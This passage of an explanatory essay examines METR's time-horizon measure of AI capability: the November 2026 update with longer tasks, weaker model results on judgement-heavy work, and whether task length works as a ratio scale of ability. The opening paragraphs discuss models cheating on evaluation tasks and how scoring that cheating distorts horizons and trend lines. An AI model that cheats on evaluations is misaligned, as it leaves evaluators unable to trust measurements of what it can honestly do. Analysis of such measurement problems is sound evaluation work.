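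None of the three rules measures what the model could have done honestly. A model that cheated might have solved the task without cheating, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting them all as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

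If cheating becomes more common in newer models, the rule for scoring it also affects the growth rate. Counting it as failure would lower the newest models' measured task lengths most and flatten the trend line, while counting it as success would steepen the line.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR's next major update came on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

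Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and depend on the lengths assigned to the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that longer tasks may not follow the existing relation between human time and difficulty. If there is another stretch where difficulty rises little with task length, a small improvement could raise the horizon sharply, while a stretch where difficulty rises steeply could make real progress look like a plateau.

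The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the 80 per cent horizon on the company's real research work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. The data cover only a few months at one company, but they are a good reason not to assume that research in general has the same doubling time as software tasks.

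### Task length and ability

METR's scale has an advantage over Stevens' because it uses time, a physical quantity with a true zero. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task in any unit. The horizon also doesn't depend on people's habits with numbers, since those who do the tasks are timed rather than asked how difficult the tasks seemed.

Growth was also exponential on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks and time estimates did not come from METR. METR found similar trends in other domains, though at very different absolute horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on tidier and messier tasks. The 2025 paper *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* takes the clarity of METR's trend as a sign that the time horizon measures something real. That seems right, since a meaningless measure would be unlikely to rise so steadily across so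 many models.

The zero point of task length is less clear in practice than in principle, because measured times include more than the work itself. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this takes 5 minutes on both a 10-minute task and a 20-minute one, the second contains three times as much actual work but takes only twice as long.

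Even perfect timing of how long people take on tasks would put only task length, and not ability, on a ratio scale. Sound pressure is also a physical quantity with a true zero, but doubling it does not show that loudness has doubled. If a model's horizon goes from one hour to two, it can do tasks that take people twice as long. The same results are equally consistent with defining ability as the logarithm of the horizon, in which case each doubling raises ability by a fixed amount and exponential growth in task length is linear growth in ability. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for AI models.

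Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could do every task human experts can do, however long, at the required success rate would have an infinite time horizon. Its ability would still be finite, so as AI approached that point, a finite improvement in ability would produce an unlimited increase in the horizon.
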